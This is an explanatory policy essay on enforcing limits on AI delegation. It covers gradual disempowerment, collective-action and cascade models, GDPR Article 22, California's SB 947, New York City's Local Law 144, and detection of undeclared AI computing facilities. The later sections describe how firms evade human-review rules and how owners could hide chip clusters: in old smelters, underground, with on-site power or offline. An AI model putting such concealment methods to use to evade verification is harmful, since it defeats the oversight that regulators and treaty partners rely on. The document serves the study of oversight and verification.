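# Policing limits on AI delegation: surveillance, coercion and the concentration of power

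## What limits on AI delegation are, and why policing them is hard

AI delegation means handing a decision or a task to an AI system that acts with little or no human judgement on the individual case. Governments, alone or jointly, could limit it by banning it for certain decisions or requiring people to declare it. The case for such limits comes mainly from researchers who fear that people will lose their influence over companies and states that no longer need human work. Unsanctioned automation means delegating what the law forbids, or hiding delegation that the law requires people to declare. It is hard to police because it can take place on any laptop and usually looks like ordinary office work.

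In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that delegation includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting a job into parts. They also treat it as a matter of degree. A system may choose freely how to reach a goal or follow a narrow instruction, and someone may monitor it continuously, occasionally, or only when an alarm goes off. A legal limit has to draw a line somewhere on these scales.

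Three invented but realistic cases show how delegating to AI can cause harm. In the first, a courier company's software scores drivers on delivery times and closes the account of anyone who falls below a cut-off, so a driver loses their livelihood without a manager reviewing the case. This goes only slightly beyond current practice. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing and logistics firms already use such systems to allocate tasks, set performance metrics and enforce norms of behaviour.

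In the second case, a retailer runs its customer support on agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own. One agent reads the complaint, another checks the order, and a third pays the refund. The only employee left in the department reads a weekly summary. Customer support rose from 0.8% of firms' AI spending in June to 13.3% in October 2026, according to figures from the American payments platform Ramp reported by Inc. Russia.

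In the third case, officials at a ministry ask one AI system to draft a regulation and another to summarise the public's objections, and the minister signs a text that nobody in the ministry has worked through. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect politicians to rely on AI in this way for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law currently is. Because the minister signs the text, a rule that required only a human signature would catch the courier company but miss the ministry, where the stakes are probably higher.

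### Why anyone would limit AI systems that obey

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. In that case, the courier company's software and the ministry's would both be working as intended.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
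2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, clerks who apply rules with some discretion, and soldiers who might refuse an order.
3. AI that can replace human work removes the second kind of influence and weakens the first. A strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force.
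4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that grow rich on automation can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion in favour of more automation.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good.

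Competition drives the third step. A firm that keeps strict human oversight makes decisions more slowly and loses customers to a rival that gives its AI more authority. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure on governments, which fear falling behind other states in defence and economic strength. The outcome can come about without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

The best historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since oil states still needed human officials and soldiers, and an automated state might not. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much influence people have lost so far, and they list ways of measuring it as future work.

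A follow-up essay, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving everyone a loyal AI would not be enough, because companies and states would buy better ones. Corporations now rely on human thinking, so a clever citizen can sometimes outwit them. The author guesses that a citizen with a cheap assistant would usually lose to a corporation with an expensive one. A corporation can also build its AIs to work together, while individuals' assistants serve many different aims. One commenter objected that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do. The two sides disagree about whether collective bargains become easier when every party gets smarter, and neither has good evidence. The author had begun experiments on bargaining between AIs but cut them to almost nothing for lack of money.

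The economic data do not yet show human work becoming dispensable. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Step three is therefore a forecast. Its defenders can answer that by the time the data show large job losses, the people who would vote for limits may have lost the leverage to get them. That is a fair point, but it also means that today's data can hardly count against the theory.

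### Why restraint needs enforcement

Even people who accept the whole argument have a reason to keep delegating. They face a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by delegating but all of them are worse off when everyone does.

As a toy example, suppose 1,000 firms can each save 5 units by delegating, but each firm's delegation does 0.01 units of harm to every firm, itself included, through the slow loss of human influence. Delegating leaves a firm 4.99 units better off whatever the others do. But if all of them delegate, each saves 5 units and loses 10, so each ends up 5 units worse off than if none had. This trap exists whenever $h < g < nh$, where $g$ is the private saving, $h$ is the harm that each act of delegation does to each firm, and $n$ is the number of firms. As $n$ grows, a smaller $h$ is enough to create the trap.

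Small firms' own estimates roughly fit this pattern. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that frequent users of AI estimate they save 16% of revenue on outside help and lose 7% to customers who use AI instead of buying from them. A firm loses the 7% whether or not it uses AI itself, so holding back would only give up the 16%. By these estimates, frequent users come out ahead even after everyone has automated. The harm that concerns Kulveit and colleagues is political and doesn't appear in any firm's accounts, which makes voluntary restraint even less likely.

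Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI autonomy and mandatory human oversight among their remedies, but they call such limits stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they expect companies to hand authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". They also warn about states or organisations that refuse to join an agreement, or join and do not comply. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

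Some firms would probably be happy to keep human managers if they could be sure that their rivals would do the same. For these firms, that assurance matters more than the threat of punishment. An agreement is credible if its members expect enough compliance from others to keep complying themselves, and it can survive a fair amount of cheating as long as that expectation holds.

### The four tasks of enforcement

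The enforcer is whoever holds the power to monitor, judge and punish under the agreement. It has four tasks: making the rule, detecting violations, attributing them to somebody, and imposing a sanction. The courier company example shows how each can go wrong.

A rule might forbid dismissal without a human decision. A company could then hire a manager who approves 300 account closures an hour with one click each, and the enforcer would have to decide whether each click counts as a human decision.

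Detection is fairly easy here because an angry driver will complain. Most automation leaves no one to complain. The small firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off, and a person who was never hired does not know that software is doing the job.

Attribution means proving who did the delegating. The courier company may say that its software supplier built the scoring system, while the supplier may say that the client chose the cut-off. Tomašev and colleagues describe chains of agents in which each passes the task to the next without examining the instruction. Longer chains make it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else.

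Sanctions range from fines and loss of access to AI services up to trade measures or force against a state. They work only on those the enforcer can reach.

Failures at each stage compound. Suppose the enforcer finds one violation in five, can prove half of those against a particular firm, and enforces a penalty in half of the proven cases. The detection probability, the chance of finding and proving a given violation within a stated period, is then 10%, and only one violation in twenty leads to an enforced penalty.

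### A few training runs, or everyday use by millions

Much thinking about AI agreements has focused on training the largest models, which is far easier to police than delegation. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres for weeks or months, which few companies can afford. Inspectors can look for the data centres and use a compute threshold (an amount of computing power above which owners must declare their chips or workloads) to identify the ones that matter.

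Delegation happens after a model is trained, and anyone with an account can do it. Those who delegate are diffuse actors, meaning the very many firms, offices and individuals who can each do so without needing anyone else. dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* that OpenAI's latest count for ChatGPT was 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. No sensible limit would restrict most of what they do. But in December 2026 the company extended "dots", agents that work on their own virtual computer and connect to more than 10,000 outside services, to its Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists among the uses an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has already bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. As with the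 courier manager, it is unclear whether that tap of approval amounts to human judgement.

AI use is also rising among companies. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and in the round from 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% said they used AI in some business function (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The share had hovered between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Use is much more common in large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

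AI use is a much wider category than delegation. The nearest figure for delegation comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey. Among its 595 respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to ITPro. The practice is still uncommon within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the highest share across all 1,719 responses at 12%, for IT. "Scaling" is the respondents' own description and doesn't show how much human checking remains.

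Other counts vary widely. Ramp records AI payments by 56.8% of its business customers, and Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals in which 41% reported using generative AI for work. Part of the gap comes from who is counted. Ramp's customers are more digital than most firms, and its data miss free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

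Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. The share of the largest firms answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, and growth in use is unlikely to explain all of that increase. In the latest round, 13.9% of firms did not know whether they used AI. The bureau had just renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in the question, on a presidential order, though nobody has established that the new name caused the confusion. These firms had little to fear from a statistician, whereas an enforcer would be questioning firms that had a reason to lie.

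Enforcers are helped by the fact that spending on AI is far more concentrated than its use. About 1% of the firms in Ramp's sample, roughly 850 companies, account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from it. Watching those companies would cover most of the spending but much less of the delegation that matters, since an automated dismissal costs almost nothing to compute and support departments often pick cheap models. The average price of processing a given amount of text also fell by 21% in a single month, according to Ramp, so any limit based on spending would allow more delegation each month.

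### The dilemma

If enforcement is weak, firms and states that comply see others profit from cheating and stop complying, and the agreement fails. If it is strong enough to prevent that, somebody must be able to inspect offices and private accounts in many countries, decide what counts as human judgement, and punish those who fall short. That comes close to the concentration of power the limits were meant to prevent, which is a lasting shift of information, coercive means or discretion to a few people or bodies whom others can no longer check or remove. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a similar trap, in which using the state to correct the economy makes everyone more dependent on the state staying responsive while AI weakens its reasons to do so. An enforcer that automated its own inspections would also employ fewer people able to refuse an order. Nick Bostrom, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose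 have all written about how surveillance in the name of safety could end in tyranny. Limiting delegation depends on a level of enforcement that keeps the agreement credible and still leaves the enforcer answerable to those it polices, and it is not obvious that one exists.

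## Deciding what to forbid and how much violation to tolerate

Governments that agree to limit AI delegation have to decide what counts as cheating and how much of it to tolerate. The tolerable amount depends on how the harm builds up. An enforcer can miss many violations if each does a little damage, but has to catch every one if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one breach

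The distinction comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the amount, as when several teams look for the same cure and one success is enough.

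Parties to an AI agreement contribute by showing restraint. The slow loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues depends mostly on the total amount of delegation, so one automated support department makes almost no difference but a hundred thousand make a large one. A single dangerous system, such as one that would design a pathogen for anybody who asked, follows the weakest-link rule, under which the restraint of 999 firms gives no protection if the thousandth releases the system.

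An agreement to limit an additive harm can be worth keeping even if many firms violate it. In the earlier toy example of 1,000 firms, delegating saved a firm 5 units and cost every firm 0.01. If 100 firms cheat, every firm loses 1 unit instead of the 10 it would lose if all of them delegated, so the agreement still prevents 90% of the harm. With $k$ cheaters, a compliant firm ends up at $-0.01k$, compared with $-5$ if everyone delegated, so compliant firms are better off with the agreement until 500 firms, half the market, are cheating.

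When a single breach is enough to cause the harm, the tolerable rate of violation is much lower. If each of $n$ firms has an independent chance $p$ of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 firms and a chance of 0.1% each, the result is 63%. To cut the yearly risk to 1%, the enforcer would have to hold each firm's chance to about one in 100,000.

Hirshleifer found that people tend to fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, because anyone's lapse leaves everyone worse off. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. This offers little reassurance when millions of people have access to AI, because one person who doesn't care or doesn't understand the danger can put everyone at risk.

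Limits on everyday delegation are thus a poor defence against a single dangerous system. Guarding against one requires control over the few organisations able to build or host it. Some acts of delegation, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, belong in the single-breach class, but only a handful of governments could commit them.

The simple sum also makes the additive case look safer than it is. A ministry or an army counts for far more than a retailer, so an agreement with 95% compliance could lose most of what it protects if the other 5% included the security services. The harm also need not grow in proportion to the violations. A strike can still work when employers can replace a third of the strikers, but it probably fails when they can replace nearly all of them. There is no good estimate of how many strikers employers must be able to replace before a strike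 fails.

### How cheating spreads

The harm might be bearable if half of all firms cheated, but the other half would probably not stay honest for long. Granovetter (1978) gave the standard explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

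In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r_t$ be the share taking part at time $t$. Then $r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$, and the process stops where $F(r) = r$. The stopping point depends on whether the distribution of thresholds has a gap, and where, but hardly at all on the average threshold.

Compliance can unravel in the same way. Suppose there are 100 competing couriers, and five cheat whatever happens. The other 95 would rather comply, but each will start cheating if too many rivals undercut it. The first will do so once 6 rivals cheat, the next once 7 do, and so on up to 100. While only five cheat, the rest keep complying, and an inspector would report a steady 95% compliance. Then a new courier enters the market and cheats. With six cheaters, the first of the 95 starts cheating too, which prompts the next, until all 101 are cheating. A rise of about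 one percentage point in the share of cheaters has destroyed the agreement, and nobody could have predicted it from the compliance figures.

The couriers were stable at five only because no firm had a threshold between 1 and 5. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) asked what happens to such gaps if people sometimes act out of character. They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of joining, $p = 1/(1+e^{m(T-L)})$, where $T$ is a person's threshold, $L$ is the percentage already taking part, and a lower $m$ means more random behaviour. At $m = 0.2$, the less random of their two main settings, a courier one cheating rival short of its threshold would still have a 45% chance of cheating, and one ten short would have a 12% chance.

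In their simulations, a little randomness let cascades continue past gaps that would otherwise have stopped them. It could even start a cascade in a group where too few people were willing to go first. Both effects were stronger in larger groups, which is a problem for an agreement that covers millions of firms and users.

These models are theoretical, and nobody knows where firms' thresholds for AI rules lie. Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test, as Macy and Evtushenko note. The models still matter for enforcement. Firms react to the rivals they can see, so violations may spread through one industry while the national rate still looks acceptable. An enforcer therefore has reason to set a tolerable rate for each industry. It also has an awkward reason to keep quiet about violations it can't stop, because announcing them could push more firms past their thresholds.

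The tolerable rate of violation is the lower of the level at which the harm becomes serious and the level at which compliant firms stop complying. In the two toy examples, those levels are 50% and 6%. An agreement can do some good even when many people break it, as American Prohibition did for a time, but only if the cheating doesn't lead the rest to cheat too.

### Results, headcounts and procedures

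An enforcer can keep cheating below a given rate only if it can recognise cheating, which depends on how the rule is worded. A rule can forbid a result, cap something that is easy to count, or prescribe a procedure.

A rule on results would let firms automate as they liked as long as wrongful dismissals, for example, stayed below a set rate. The enforcer would need only the figures and could stay out of the firm's daily work. This suits harms that appear in a single firm's records, but the loss of human influence does not appear there. A firm can also improve its reported results by choosing what to measure or by not measuring at all.

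Countable proxies include the computing power a firm uses, the number of people it employs and the number of AI agents it runs. Staff numbers are the easiest to check because payroll tax records already include them, but a firm can keep people on without giving them important work. An engineer can get around a cap on agents by merging ten of them into one program that does the same work. A cap on computing power, like a limit on spending, would miss uses that need little of either, such as automated dismissal.

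Other fields have long had this problem, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, reviews some examples. Regulated firms and the auditors they paid have fabricated air-quality data, and official readings were biased where local politicians could choose the monitor sites. Measurements are least reliable near the legal threshold, so stand-in measures are more useful for choosing whom to inspect than for proving a violation.

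A procedural rule requires a human to make the decision or at least take part in it. It restricts delegation directly, which the other two approaches do only approximately. The courier company could evade it in the obvious way, by having a manager click to approve every closure.

### Telling a decision from a signature

The oldest relevant law is the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits certain decisions about individuals if they are "based solely on automated processing". The word "solely" had long troubled lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. On a literal reading, a single click by a bank clerk would exempt a loan refusal from the article.

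The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA's software scores how likely a person is to repay, and a bank uses the score to grant or refuse a loan. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank makes the final decision on the loan.

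Their reasoning rested on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Bank staff might take part, but they made no difference to the result. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, point out that the duty to comply then falls on the credit agency.

That makes enforcement much easier. One agency may supply scores to many banks, so an enforcer has fewer parties to police, and a supplier can no longer avoid responsibility by blaming its client. The ban also applies without anyone having to invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. If courts applied the same reasoning to the courier company, its software supplier could be held responsible for the account closures.

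An enforcer that measures "almost all" by comparing the software's recommendations with the final decisions might wrongly flag a careful manager as a violator (a false positive), simply because the software is usually right. Suppose the courier's software is wrong in 2 of every 100 closures it recommends. A manager who studies every case will overturn about two, and one who reads nothing can get the same record by overturning two at random.

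Inspectors could tell the two managers apart by planting cases with known errors and seeing who catches them. They could also check the time spent on each case. They would see from a log that the manager who approved 300 closures an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each, although a manager could inflate the recorded time by leaving a file open without reading it. Both checks require detailed records of the reviewer's work, so keeping humans in charge would mean watching them more closely at work.

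### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and assists or replaces human discretion. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's own data that the system used. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

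The statute does not define "primarily", so a courier company could claim that its delivery scores were one factor among several and that it owed the driver no review or notice. Corroboration is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may look at managers' evaluations, personnel files or interviews, but may instead use the same data that produced the score. A manager who confirms that the late deliveries in the file match those in the score has arguably corroborated the dismissal. An earlier version of the statute would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to a California Legislature analysis.

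The burden of proof is probably the best feature for an enforcer. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer holds the records. However, the clause covers "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the main duties concern "disciplinary or termination" ones. The mismatch looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and an employer's lawyer could use it to argue that the burden doesn't shift in dismissal cases.

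The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's right to sue for damages and made enforcement optional for the commissioner instead of mandatory. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

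SB 947 is narrower than SB 7, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. SB 7, whose text is in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025), covered independent contractors, as many courier drivers are, whereas SB 947 protects employees. SB 7 would also have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before first using a system for decisions such as pay, schedules, promotion and dismissal, to tell job applicants about hiring systems, and to keep an up-to-date list of every system in use. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to the advance notice as too burdensome. SB 7's rules on human review were only a little stricter, since the reviewer had to compile other relevant information "if any".

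The list is probably the greatest loss for enforcers, because an inspector could have asked for it on arrival. Under SB 947, the first outward sign of a system may be the notice to a dismissed employee, and the employer sends that notice only if it decides for itself that it relied primarily on the software.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried letting employers judge whether a rule applies to them. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define as relying on a tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule people. Two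 employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its process.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the findings and writing to employers, the researchers counted 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". Their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the share may differ elsewhere, but the ambiguity would remain in any sample.

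The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for jobs in New York.

The published audits also show how firms can influence a measure of results by choosing what to publish. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares one group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published ratios probably come from the employers with the best results.

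Official enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore excluded employers that had published none.

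Otherwise the department waited for complaints, and very few came. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Better call handling would help, but rejected applicants seldom know that software made the choice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

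The department also cited a lack of resources. It accepted most of the recommendations but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Sources disagree on whether it has the legal power to look for violations. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no proactive powers of investigation, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

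An enforcer in this position can't keep cheating under 6%, or under any other figure, because it doesn't know how many firms the rule covers. An agreement could avoid the problem by making firms declare every system that scores people or recommends decisions about them, whatever weight they give it. Failure to declare would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would need to settle the meaning of "primarily" until an inspector had the list. The drawbacks are that firms would file many trivial declarations and that a central record would hold a good deal of information about how every firm makes its decisions.

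Even that rule would not cover the ministry in the earlier example. The software there doesn't score people or decide individual cases, so Article 22 and the two American laws don't cover it either. A rule for ministers would have to test whether officials understand and can defend what they sign, which an inspector could learn only by questioning them.

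## Finding undeclared computing facilities

A duty to declare AI systems only works if the enforcer can find undeclared ones. Software is easy to hide, but large AI models need chips that are expensive, give off a lot of heat and come from very few makers. Most proposals for international AI agreements therefore focus on finding and monitoring these chips, mainly to stop people from training dangerous new models.

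*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides the work into three parts: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden. It also examines how small a facility can get before each part becomes unworkable. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and covers only what is technically possible, not what is legally or politically possible.

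Preventing misuse of monitored chips is the most manageable part, because inspectors know where the chips are. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power. The enforcer could also record each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored site, or halt production if that failed. Both jobs cost more as the rules extend to smaller facilities, but Koopmanschap and Barten think they remain feasible.

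Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) may be too hopeful about tracking new chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their draft treaty would track chips much more closely than today's export controls do, but some would probably still go missing.

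The first reason searches for hidden chips fail is that the enforcer does not know where to start. Smaller facilities give off fewer physical signs, and more innocent buildings look like them.

### How size gives a data centre away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building must remove. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously. Cooling towers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

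| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Premises with similar power use or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
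| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks unusual from above, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those on a hospital roof, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

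The best test of satellite detection used an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, the largest drawing 3.2 MW. The method could therefore start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. They estimate that detection works down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this estimate rests on Clymer's analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may do better.

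Sharper images would help only a little. Aircraft can photograph a building in much finer detail, but only from the outside. The satellite company SatVu offers heat images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. These could show that a supposedly empty warehouse was running hot, but they probably wouldn't distinguish 1 MW of AI chips from a supermarket's freezers.

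Electricity records offer a separate check, because a data centre's power use hardly changes at night, while an office's falls sharply. A constant 10 MW load stands out to the utility that supplies it, but so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 such mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A data centre that draws only 0.1 MW looks like any business with a cold store.

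Informants are less useful for finding small sites because fewer people know the sites exist. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 98% if 200 people know about the site, but below 10% if only five do. A careful violator would also choose loyal staff, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

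### How many doors to knock on

The number of candidate buildings rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The figures for sites above 10 MW are probably too low, because they omit many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves.

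If an inspection team can check one building a day for 250 days a year, two to six teams could visit every data centre above 10 MW within a year. That seems realistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Covering every data centre above 0.1 MW would take 40 to 120 teams.

Unlike a known data centre, a hidden one would pass for some other kind of building. The United States alone has millions of commercial electricity customers whose premises could conceal a 0.1 MW load. Visiting two million of them would take 8,000 teams a year. Suppose 20 of those two million were hiding AI chips, and a computer search of electricity bills flagged all 20 along with 1% of the rest. There would be about 20,000 false positives, and only about one in a thousand flagged customers would be a violator.

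A limit that covers small sites also pushes the enforcer towards more intrusive methods, such as searching premises and recruiting informants, because satellites are the first to become unreliable as sites get smaller. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites need none, but aircraft need permission to fly over, electricity records require the utility's help, and inspectors must enter the building.

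### When the owner is hiding

Everything so far assumes that the owner has not tried to hide the site. To hide it, an owner could put the chips in an old smelter that already has heavy power lines, or generate electricity on site so that no utility has a record of it. Building the facility underground would hide it from cameras, and disconnecting it from the internet would remove traffic that could reveal it. Sensors can detect an underground facility by picking up vibrations from its cooling equipment, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site and not to search a whole country.

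Scher and colleagues suggest ways to counter some of these tricks. For example, inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter, and satellites would probably spot a transmission line being buried. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of the larger size would be hard to conceal.

Concealment is a bigger problem when a government does it. A government can compel a private company to hand over sales records and let inspectors in. But if the government is hiding the site, it controls the airspace, the power company and the police. Other members of the agreement would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and sales records from outside the country.

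### Chips with an owner but no address

The enforcer could instead trace where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together complete a training run too large for any one of them.

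The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch does not name individually, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere.

Most of those smaller owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists specialist cloud companies, state-backed projects and research laboratories among them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could also be spread across 10,000 sites of 100 each, or 62,500 sites of 16.

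Tracing a chip to an owner doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and then divides the chips among buyers. Most of the total is fairly easy to assign because five American technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), another survey of public data, covered an estimated 10% to 20% of capacity.

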